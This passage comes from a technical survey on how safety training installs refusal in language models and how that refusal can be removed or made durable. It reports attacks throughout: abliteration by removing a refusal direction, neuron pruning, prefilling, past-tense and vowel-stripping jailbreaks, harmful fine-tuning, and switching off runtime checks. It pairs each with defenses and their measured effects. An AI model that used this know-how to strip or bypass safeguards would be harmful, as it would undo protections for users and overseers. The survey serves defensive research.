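where $z$ is the input that $W$ multiplies and $\delta$ is the gradient arriving at its output. The paths above the module determine $\delta$, but $z$ depends on the work of every module below. In a 32-layer model, only two modules lie above the MLP of layer 30, so its gradient arrives along very short paths. Yet 61 modules have already written to the stream it reads. A weight update that followed a short path could therefore teach this MLP to favor "I cannot" in response to the result of a long chain.

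### Small changes to many weights

In an influential early study of preference optimization, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined toxic language rather than refusal. They identified MLP neurons that promote insults and obscenities in GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that continues text, then used DPO to train the model to prefer nontoxic continuations. Training on about 6,000 pairs of examples lowered its toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

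Safety training barely changed the weights of the model that Lee and colleagues studied. Every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the vectors that promote toxicity remained. The neurons that write these vectors became less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted. The researchers traced this shift to tiny changes in many neurons of earlier MLPs. When they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, which showed that the trained model could still produce toxic text but had learned to avoid it.

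A small average change in the weights can cause a large change in the computation because small effects from many neurons add up. If 10,000 neurons each add 0.001 along the same direction, the residual stream moves by 10. If their signs were random, it would typically move by about 0.1.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found this account incomplete. They applied DPO to four models and recorded each neuron's average activation afterwards. They then fixed selected neurons in each original model at these averages. The table shows how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

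| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that moved away from toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 117% |

To find the larger set, Yang and colleagues calculated how far each neuron's output moved along a toxicity direction $w$ of length one:

$$\Delta_i = (m_i v_i - m_i' v_i')\cdot w$$

Here $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, $v_i$ is the vector it writes, and primes mark values after DPO. A positive result means the neuron contributes less toxicity after DPO. The researchers sorted these neurons into four groups by whether $v_i$ points toward or away from toxicity and whether $m_i$ was positive or negative before training. Neurons that write toxic vectors became less active, and those that write opposing vectors became more active.

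The result is strong evidence against a small set of toxic neurons as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence about what the correct explanation is, because the four groups contain 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them for having moved in the right direction. Fixing them all at their new values should reproduce most of the effect.

The experiment also shows a limit on how far these findings apply to refusal. Yang and colleagues gave each neuron the same fixed activation on every prompt, so most of DPO's effect on toxicity did not require the model to distinguish between prompts in a new way. Refusal does, because a fixed push toward "I cannot" would make a model refuse to give a bread recipe as readily as instructions for a bomb. Safety training therefore has to create or strengthen a link between the content of a request and the response.

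### Refusal before safety training

Some of that link exists in base models. *SafeEvo* reports that base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused between 16% and 48% of harmful queries from one test set. To find the neurons responsible, the researchers froze the weights and learned a mask that switches individual MLP neurons on or off. The training objective favored a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on their own and whose removal would make the model give harmful answers.

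The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons. For each circuit, the model refused every new harmful query when the other neurons were switched off, and none when only the circuit was switched off. On HarmBench, switching off the circuit in base Llama raised the rate of harmful answers from 48% to 91%, far more than switching off random neurons did.

The circuits were probably less complete before the search than these results suggest. Learning a mask is a form of training, and it can combine neurons into a behavior they did not previously produce together. A circuit that refused every request, harmful or not, would also score 100% on harmful queries. Repeated searches of the same model found circuits that overlapped by 26% on average, whereas two random sets of this size would overlap by less than 0.5%. The base model therefore seems to have several ways to refuse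 that share some neurons.

The circuit changed gradually during safety training. After several training steps, it overlapped about 60% with the base model's circuit. In a separate test, training only the neurons of the original circuit reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers from 50% to an average of 5.5% over four runs. Training an equal number of random neurons reduced it to 20%. Training the existing circuit is therefore more effective than training random neurons, but training can produce refusal without it.

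Training confined to the circuit left the base model's attention weights unchanged. Every route to refusal needs at least one attention module, so these models must have reused those weights for that step, although changes in the MLPs could still alter where the heads attend. The experiment does not show how many modules the route passes through.

### Three ways to train a refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether the training method changes the resulting circuit. They trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, all starting from the base model. The first version used ordinary SFT. The second used reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), which trains the model to write out why a request is safe or harmful before responding. The third used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on a preferred response while lowering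 the odds of a rejected one and, unlike DPO, needs no frozen reference model.

SFT and Ra-SFT training made three passes over 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from a safety dataset, for a total of only about 470 weight updates. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it. Some differences between the methods may therefore come from the data.

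The table shows how often jailbreaks from WildJailbreak succeeded and how often each model refused harmless prompts from XSTest, which is designed to provoke mistaken refusals. It also lists the component with the largest measured effect on refusal. Stability is the average correlation between the ranking of components and the rankings from resampled prompts, where 1 means the ranking never changed.

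| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Top component | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 59.6% | Layer 30, head 25 | 0.75 |
| Llama | Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 42.8% | Layer 31, MLP | 0.81 |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | Layer 29, MLP | 0.63 |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | Layer 40, MLP | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 0.8% | Layer 39, MLP | 0.93 |
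| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | Layer 38, MLP | 0.39 |
| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 62.4% | Layer 32, MLP | 0.79 |
| Qwen | Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 24.0% | Layer 31, MLP | 0.90 |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | Layer 32, MLP | 0.87 |

ORPO gave the best protection against jailbreaks in all three models. Models trained with Ra-SFT refused fewer harmless prompts than those trained with SFT, and Gemma trained with Ra-SFT refused almost none.

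To locate the circuits, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Let $D$ be the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. When they replaced a value in the harmful run with its counterpart from the harmless run, they scored the effect as

$$\Delta = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}{D_{\text{harmless}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}$$

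A score of 1 means the patch made the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt. A negative score means the patch strengthened the refusal, so the original value had been reducing it.

They first patched the residual stream at each layer, and the effect peaked in late layers in all nine models. This is weak evidence of where the model computes the refusal, because replacing the stream after the last layer should transfer the harmless response whatever happened earlier. They then looked for individual heads and MLPs, but only in the five layers with the largest effects, using a gradient estimate to shortlist the heads. The search would have missed any early modules outside those layers that a late one depended on. For some components, the gradient estimate had the opposite sign from the exact result, which shows that gradients can misjudge a module's role in refusal.

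Within these late layers, the circuits differed. In Llama, the strongest component after SFT was an attention head that opposed refusal, with a score of −0.33. That head scored −0.20 after Ra-SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly over many components, each scoring between 0.24 and 0.47, which explains why their rankings were unstable. MLPs dominated in Qwen under all three methods.

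Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Ra-SFT consistently installs a distinct kind of circuit. The refusal directions support this. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction. The component results are less consistent. The top MLP after Ra-SFT strongly promoted refusal in Llama (score 0.90) but opposed it in Gemma (−0.44) and Qwen (−0.36).

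Part of the difference may come from the written reasoning. The Ra-SFT versions of Gemma and Qwen write a verdict on the request before they answer, so the refusal can draw on that text, as in the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. The SFT and ORPO models have no such text when they start refusing. The Ra-SFT version of Llama often skipped the reasoning on direct harmful requests.

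The researchers also added the refusal direction to the stream at different layers. In Gemma's Ra-SFT version, adding it at layers 22 to 26, where the direction was prominent, reduced successful jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the later layers where patching had the largest effects reduced them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Modules between the two locations may amplify the signal, which would make the path longer. But the stream's magnitude also grows with depth, so an addition of the same size has less influence in later layers.

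From these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues propose three properties that safety training should have:

- Refusal does not depend on a few components.
- Steering a model toward safety leaves its other abilities intact.
- Developers can correct safety behavior with small, local changes.

None of the methods achieved all three. In Llama after SFT, adding the refusal direction reduced accuracy on exam questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and adding more of it reduced accuracy to zero. Gemma's accuracy stayed roughly constant, but adjusting a single attention head did not correct its excessive refusals after ORPO. Ra-SFT was easier to correct in Gemma, but its circuit was uneven, and its reasoning means every answer requires more computation.

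The paper calls this a trilemma, which suggests that the three properties cannot coexist, but nine models and three training methods are not enough to establish that. The first and third properties are in tension, though, because a behavior that many components support is hard to change by editing one of them.

### Repetitive refusals

Whatever the method, the refusals in safety data tend to be similar. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that distinct word pairs made up only 4.8% of all word pairs in the responses of one safety dataset, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. Two other safety datasets were more varied, at 10.3% and 15.2%.

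Researchers trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 examples each, varying the proportion of safety data. The reported rate of false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% with 40% safety data and 97% with only safety data. A rate of 63% without safety data is surprisingly high, so either the model had another reason to refuse or the measure also counts something other than false refusals.

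The residual stream changed at the same time. Liu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and compared the third direction with its counterpart in the model trained without safety data. The cosine similarity between the two fell to 0.85 at 40% safety data and 0.75 at 100%. Liu and colleagues attribute the false refusals to this distortion, which they trace to repetitive data. But the experiment varied the amount of safety data, not its repetitiveness, so more varied refusals might have had the same effect.

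An extra training term that acts on the residual stream raised the model's score on harmless XSTest prompts from 0.51 to 0.86. The paper describes this term as penalizing variance concentrated in a few directions, but the formula it gives rewards such concentration. The improvement therefore does not confirm the proposed cause.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused to answer "How can I smash my exam next week?" This mistake suggests a short path from the word "smash" to a stock refusal. Repetitive data could encourage such a path, because any feature that many harmful prompts share would help the model predict the same few opening words. However, a longer computation could produce the same mistake, and principal components cannot distinguish between the two.

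A result from Nguyen and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. Roughly 16 of 420 attacks succeeded against the ORPO version of Qwen, and about 11 of those removed the vowels from the request. Removing vowels would defeat a detector that depends on particular words, but it would also disrupt a long chain of computation that begins by recognizing those words.

### Added, reused and bypassed computation

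Reuse of existing paths has the best support of the three. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, and training can strengthen this behavior without changing any attention weights. This agrees with the premise that brief training adjusts existing paths, but it weakens the inference that the path to refusal must be short. A base model has long paths for working out what a text means, and a small update could connect one of them to a refusal.

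Training also adds something, since even random neurons could learn to support refusal. The additions may be many small parallel contributions, as in the toxicity studies, or changes that depend on one another. *Localizing Safety Alignment* reports that transplanting additional safety-trained MLP blocks sometimes reduced refusals, so the changes in different layers interact, though this doesn't show that they form a chain.

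The evidence for bypassing comes mainly from research on toxicity, where the original neurons remained but became less active. The long-path account uses "bypass" differently, to mean a short route that carries compliance around the modules that would produce a refusal. Lee and colleagues' model still ran every module, but the altered residual stream activated some neurons less.

A developer with both the base and the trained weights could further test whether training made parallel additions or built a chain. They would apply the weight changes to one module at a time, then to pairs and larger groups, and record when the model starts refusing. If each change contributed to refusal by itself, training probably made parallel additions. If a change in a later module worked only when a change in an earlier module was also present, training may have built a chain. The developer would then have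 to bypass the unchanged modules below the earliest effective change, because the longest part of the route could already have existed in the base model.

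## Attempts to make refusal harder to remove

Developers who want refusal to survive attacks often describe the goal as "deep" safety training. In terms of the route through the network, "deep" could mean that refusal depends on a longer chain of modules, reaches the output by more independent routes, or shares its computation with abilities the model needs for ordinary work. Most published defenses are designed for something else, such as refusing later in a reply or spreading refusal over more neurons. Their results still give some indication of which property would make refusal more durable.

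### Refusing later in the reply

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. To remedy this, they trained models on examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Researchers later explained why ordinary training does not produce this behavior.

According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so later tokens give training little to correct. For the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, the derivative with respect to that token's logit is $p-1$, and its size measures the training signal. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, the signal is 0.95. After "I can't assist with", the model might give "that" a probability of 0.98, and the signal would be 0.02. Real probabilities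 are less extreme, settling at around 0.5 for later tokens in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the signal there is weaker but far from zero.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the pattern partly to "computational path length". They mean the chain of earlier tokens that a later token depends on, not a path through modules. Training processes a whole reply in one pass, and every token's prediction comes from the same stack of layers, so the gradient from the hundredth token crosses no more modules than the gradient from the first.

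Qi and colleagues' remedy works well against some attacks. Bach and colleagues report that in Llama-2-7B-Chat it lowered the success rate of prefilling from 23.0% to 0.8%, and that of optimized suffixes from 51.0% to 1.6%. But Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) that the protection weakens as the forced opening gets longer. After 500 tokens of harmful text, a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT with this training refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the original. Against AutoDAN, which searches for fluent jailbreak prompts, it did no better than the original, with 94% of attacks succeeding compared with 92%.

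Further training also removed the protection quickly. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions, its refusal rate under a 100-token harmful opening fell from 90% to 10% within 50 steps. The remedy can also make a model less useful. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that Llama-3-8B answered 98% of harmless but alarming-looking prompts without the remedy and 26% with it. The model's conversation score fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10.

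Zhang and colleagues instead leave the weights unchanged. In a chat model, a few formatting tokens called the assistant header mark the start of each reply. Their method reinserts this header at intervals as the model writes, for example every 100 tokens, and has the model generate a short continuation from there. If the continuation is a refusal, the system stops the original reply. A second version skips the continuation and detects harm with a linear probe on the residual stream at the inserted header.

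After 500 tokens of harmful text, the first version restored refusal on AdvBench to 90.8% in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the probe reached 100%. The probe flagged only 0.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, whereas Gemma refused 14.0%. After 1,000 steps of further training on harmless data, the probe still caught over 99% of replies with 100-token harmful openings, and after training on harmful data it caught about 90%. However, anyone who controls the software that runs the model can switch these checks off.

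Any-Depth Alignment extends refusal to greater token depth without lengthening its computational path. The model keeps the same weights and modules, and the inserted header only lets the existing path to refusal start at another position. Training could achieve something similar. Suppose one attention head attends to "bomb" at the end of the prompt and promotes "I cannot". If training made the same head do this 200 tokens into a reply, the path would still pass through one module.

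*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds that refusing for longer is not enough, because a short piece of harmful text can redirect a reply even after a long refusal. The paper recommends training models to recover at any point in a reply. The computational path to refusal, whether short or long, would then have to work at every token position.

### Changing the states behind harmful answers

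*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced a method, now known as circuit breakers, that trains the model so that its internal state while writing harmful text no longer resembles the original model's. The name refers to interrupting a harmful reply, not to short paths.

Let $h(x)$ be the original model's representation of a text $x$ and $h'(x)$ the new model's. For harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary texts $x_r$, the two losses are

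$$\mathcal L_s=\max\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h'(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal L_r=\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The first loss reaches zero when the new representation is at right angles to the old one. The second keeps representations of ordinary text where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal L_s+\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal L_r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, so the harmful texts gain weight as training proceeds. The researchers often left out the harmful requests and kept only the harmful answers, because with the request present the original model would tend to refuse and its state would not be the one they wanted to change.

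In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average rate of harmful compliance across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Under prefilling, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The two attacks that manipulated the model's input embeddings or internal representations still succeeded 9.6% and 8.7% of the time. General ability hardly changed, and one conversation score moved from 8.05 to 8.00. In a Mistral model, the average compliance rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8%.

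Later comparisons were less consistent. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tested circuit breakers against a simple attack that rewrites a request in the past tense. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate from 42% to zero but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals from 28.9% to 84.8%. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they caused almost no extra refusals but gave little protection, lowering the attack's success rate only from 51% to 47% in Qwen and from 38% to 36% in Gemma. Nobody designed this attack to defeat circuit breakers, so an adaptive attack, designed for that purpose, might succeed more often.

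Circuit breakers act on the computation that leads to a harmful answer rather than the one that leads to a refusal, and the interrupted reply may be incoherent text. The training loss changes the whole representation, whichever paths produced it. The method could therefore work whether refusal normally takes a short path or a long one, so its success is not evidence for either account.

*TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to cut the harmful paths themselves. The method finds neurons in an early layer that respond to harmful content, sets them to zero, and measures which later neurons change. It then weakens the later neurons that changed most and were most active. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average share of attacks that failed rose from 63.2% to 99.6%, compared with 97.4% for circuit breakers.

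The paper describes this as a path-level method, but its score combines all the routes from the early neurons to a later one. A neuron reached directly along the skip connections could score the same as one reached through forty modules. Shi and colleagues would have had to hold the modules in between at their original outputs to distinguish the two cases.

### More directions and more neurons

Arditi and colleagues' attack on the refusal direction also works as a permanent edit to the weights, often called abliteration. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that abliteration succeeds because refusals are short and formulaic. They trained three small models on 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They added 5,711 ordinary examples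 to preserve other abilities.

Abliteration lowered the original Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 20.7%, but the retrained version still refused 92.7% of them. The two Qwen2.5 models that Abu Shairah and colleagues retrained also kept refusing more than 90%. Some of the apparent refusals may have been incoherent text, since only 89.1% of the retrained Llama's replies were coherent after abliteration. Even if every incoherent reply was counted as a refusal, coherent refusals would still make up 81.8% of its replies.

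The retraining lowered Llama's accuracy on exam questions only slightly, from 47.5% to 46.4%. Abliterating the retrained model then lowered it to 41.8%, while abliterating the original model lowered accuracy by less than one point. The more that removing a direction weakened refusal, the more it tended to damage other abilities. The researchers infer that refusal had become more entangled with the model's general abilities, which would be a form of coupling.

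Another possible explanation for the result is that the longer replies moved refusal to a later token position without making it much more redundant. The attack estimates its direction from the prompt, at a point where the retrained model is about to describe the topic rather than refuse. When the model does refuse, it can draw on the overview it has just written, much as a reasoning model can draw on its chain of thought. An attacker who looked for the direction immediately before the explicit refusal might therefore do better.

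Coalson and Hong build redundancy into the training. They find a refusal direction, remove it from the residual stream on harmful prompts, and train the model to refuse without it. They then repeat the process, each time finding another direction and removing all the directions found so far.

After ten rounds with Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. The model that reached only 1% had been trained to refuse under almost exactly the condition it was tested in, so its result does not show how it would respond to the removal of a newly discovered direction. Three of the ten directions, each added alone, made the model refuse over 90% of harmless requests. The last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later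 rounds may have taught the model a nonlinear mechanism that their method cannot detect.

They also tested six jailbreak methods on five models, and optimized three of the attacks against each defended model. The attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% against four other defenses, although the difference from the best of these was not statistically significant. Llama-3-8B still answered 92% of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts, down from 98%. The largest remaining weakness was in Gemma-2-9B, where an attack that reverses the word order succeeded 21.5% of the time. This attack may prevent the model from recognizing the harm, in which case adding more refusal directions would not help.

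Coalson and Hong's results are good evidence that refusal no longer depends on one direction, but a single route could still write all ten.

Other researchers spread refusal over more neurons. SafeNeuron (2026) freezes the neurons most important for safety during preference training, so that the model has to learn to use other neurons for refusal. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) object that the important neurons change as the weights change. Their method periodically identifies these neurons again, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them. They report attack success rates near zero in three models, even against attackers who know about the defense. However, they choose neurons whose activity predicts that a prompt is harmful, and these may not be the neurons that cause refusal.

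Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, choose neurons by their estimated effect on refusal. Each neuron's score is the average of

$$\max\left(0,\;-a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right)$$

where $a$ is its activation and $L$ is the loss on a refusal. If $a$ is 2 and the derivative is $-0.3$, switching off the neuron should raise the loss by about 0.6. They switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training and randomly switch off 15% of the others at each step. They then restore all the neurons and attack the finished model. The table gives the share of 313 harmful prompts that each attack made the model answer.

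| Model | Training | Strongest neuron-pruning attack | Removing the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 89.1% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SafeNeuron | 58.5% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Xie and colleagues | 2.9% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 56.2% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SafeNeuron | 6.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Xie and colleagues | 2.2% | 5.4% |

With the defense, Qwen still refused without its most important refusal neurons, but removing a single direction made it comply almost every time. The simplest explanation is that many neurons write to that direction or depend on it, so the remaining neurons can compensate for lost ones but not for the loss of the direction itself. In Llama, the defense resisted both attacks, although removing the direction had also been less effective against the original model.

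The method did not reduce any of the model's measured abilities. Qwen's accuracy on grade-school math rose from 73.6% to 80.7% and remained high after pruning. But when Xie and colleagues trained Qwen without the masking, or with only one of its two parts, pruning succeeded on only 6.7% to 12.1% of prompts. Most of the improvement from 89.1% therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning on their data, not from the masking.

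They also pruned the defended Qwen model repeatedly. It still refused after two rounds, and each time different neurons in other layers took over. This is evidence of parallel routes through the MLPs. Since the training changed only MLP weights, those routes may still rely on the same attention heads to move information about the request to the end of the prompt.

### Repairing selected heads and neurons

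Targeted repair changes only the components that seem to cause a particular failure. Park and colleagues traced the connections between modules in successful and failed past-tense attacks, then selected the attention heads that appeared only in the successful ones. Zeroing these heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, while zeroing random heads reduced it by one or two percentage points.

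The full method, ASGuard, first learns how much to scale each channel of the selected heads so that the model refuses. It then fine-tunes the model on refusals with this scaling in place, and finally removes the scaling. The table shows the results, with refusals measured on the same harmless prompts as for circuit breakers.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless prompts refused before | Harmless prompts refused after |
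|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

Exam scores hardly changed, but all four models refused many more harmless requests, so much of the protection may come from a stronger general tendency to refuse. The repair also helped somewhat against an attack it did not target, lowering the success rate of optimized suffixes in Llama from 15% to 1%. Park and colleagues used the traced connections to choose heads rather than to measure path lengths, so their results do not show whether the past-tense attack bypasses a long chain or blocks a short one.

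*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only neurons whose activity distinguishes harmful from ordinary prompts, and gives neurons with similar activity the same update. Training an average of 0.4 million parameters lowered the average jailbreak success rate in text models from 44.5% to 1.1%. Adjusting the same groups of neurons could also restore safety in models that other developers had fine-tuned, and in ten such models the rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%.

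This makes safety easy to repair, but not necessarily hard to remove. Behrouzi and colleagues consider only attackers who send prompts to a hosted model. An attacker with the weights could presumably use the same list of neurons to undo the repair. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* introduces *SN-Tune*, which also trains a small set of safety neurons. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, it barely helped against pruning, which still succeeded on 87.2% of prompts.

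### Which kind of depth would add durability

A longer chain is the least promising of the three properties. Suppose refusal needs every step in a chain, and each step has a 95% chance of surviving an attack. A chain of three steps then survives 86% of the time, and a chain of thirty only 21%. An attacker who targets the weakest step would do better still, and a longer chain offers more steps to choose from. Extra steps might make refusal more accurate by helping a model understand disguised requests, but they would make refusal more durable only if they were harder to break.

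Independent routes improve the odds considerably. With three separate routes of three steps each, at least one survives 99.7% of the time. If all three share their first step, that drops to 94.9%. Long chains remain fragile even with backups, since at least one of three separate thirty-step chains survives only 52% of the time. The two Qwen columns in Xie and colleagues' results show a real example of redundancy with a shared weak point, in which thousands of replaceable neurons all depended on one direction.

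Another approach is to couple refusal to the computation the model uses to interpret requests, so that an attacker who destroys that computation also loses the useful answer. Current models offer some basis for this, since *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that the neurons behind safety and helpfulness overlap heavily. But overlap can also make safety training damage helpfulness, and closely coupled refusals may be harder for developers to correct.

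Coupling would also have to cover the whole route to refusal. Probe results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that models still recognize harmful text after fine-tuning stops them from refusing it. Recognition may survive because the model has to process the text's meaning anyway. The link from recognition to refusal has no such protection in most models, and an attacker can cut it with little damage to other abilities. The longer refusals from Abu Shairah and colleagues are the best evidence so far that training can make this link harder to cut without such damage, but they tested removing only one direction at a time.

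Fine-tuning is a harder test of refusal than removing parts of the model, because it can weaken every refusal path at once. Even if ten refusal directions can compensate for one another's removal, all ten could fade during the same 50 steps of fine-tuning. Coupling refusal to computation that harmless tasks also use should help it survive fine-tuning on those tasks, since they would preserve the shared computation. It would help less against someone who trains the model on harmful answers, because that training can preserve the model's understanding of a request and change only how it responds.

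## What interpretability methods can show about the route of refusal

A developer would have to measure paths to find out whether a defense lengthened the path to refusal or added a second one. Most interpretability methods measure components, and each misses part of a route. Some newer methods measure whole paths, but researchers have tried them mainly on image classifiers and language tasks other than refusal.

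### Output attribution favors late components

Output attribution measures how much the vector that a component writes to the residual stream raises the logits of refusal tokens relative to those of answer tokens. It measures only direct effects, so a head that starts a refusal by activating later heads can score close to zero. In Qwen3-8B, the gate head that Frank identified ranked 149th of 1,152 heads by output attribution, and 292nd on a larger set of prompts.

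*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) used a similar score to find heads that answer a question from the meaning of a passage. The top heads were mostly in late layers, and removing 50 of them from Qwen3-8B cut its answer score from 0.401 to zero. Activation patching, which includes indirect effects, also favored late layers, but only two heads were in the top ten for both methods. Attribution for refusal could likewise identify the right layers but the wrong heads for reconstructing a chain.

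### Self-repair can hide a component's role

Ablation captures indirect effects, but other components may compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated for part of its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this kind of compensation across model families and sizes, though it is rarely complete.

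In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Mary" leads "John" by 2.57 logits in the intact model, and removing all three heads changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Gong and colleagues prove that an idle backup head in the intact model can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one by its activation, its gradient or the effect of removing it alone.

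Gong and colleagues' method removes the main heads, then measures how much more each remaining head matters. It scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backup heads (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. It would also suit refusal, because Kwon removed heads one at a time and so could have missed backups. Removing three suspected refusal heads from Kwon's main model and then testing the other 333 would take 668 runs per prompt, far fewer than testing every pair. But the result depends on which heads are removed first. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40.

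Some apparent repair may not involve a backup at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons by a dose $\lambda$, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict then followed

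$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ is its contribution at dose zero and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had a negative $\gamma_r$. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights, because they push against the signal in the intact model and relax when it weakens.

Suppose a head adds 5 units to refusal directly, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Removing the head then lowers refusal by only 3 units, because the counterweight stops subtracting its 2. This smaller drop is not evidence of a second route to refusal, since the counterweight may have no information of its own about the request. Removing the head's output by varying amounts would help to distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup. A backup should stay inactive until the head's signal falls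 far enough, while a counterweight changes in proportion to the signal. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task were counterweights, which suggests that apparent backups are not always dormant.

### Patching a site and patching a path

Activation patching shows that a value at some site matters, but its effect combines every path through that site. This was also the difficulty with patching the skip branches in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, change the input to chosen paths only. They first rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For two modules, this gives

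$$x_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2\big(x_2+f_1(x_3)\big)$$

Here $x_3$ feeds the path through both modules. To test that path, an experimenter would put a harmless prompt into $x_3$ and the harmful prompt into the other three copies. The second module processes the mixed input as it would any other, so the test works even if the modules are nonlinear.

The method can show that a standard explanation is incomplete. In a two-layer model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of how two heads continue a repeated phrase such as "the quick brown fox". The paths in that explanation accounted for 28.2% of the effect. The researchers then added paths in three rounds, partly by inspecting where heads attended, and the expanded set accounted for 73.5%.

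Path patching tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient, so it can miss others that also contribute. If nine identical paths decided a refusal by majority vote, any five would pass the test and the other four would go undetected. Researchers also have to choose which paths to test, and a 64-module model has too many to try individually. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traces paths through attention automatically, but it keeps only those that receive the most attention, and memory limits confined its experiments to models with a billion parameters.

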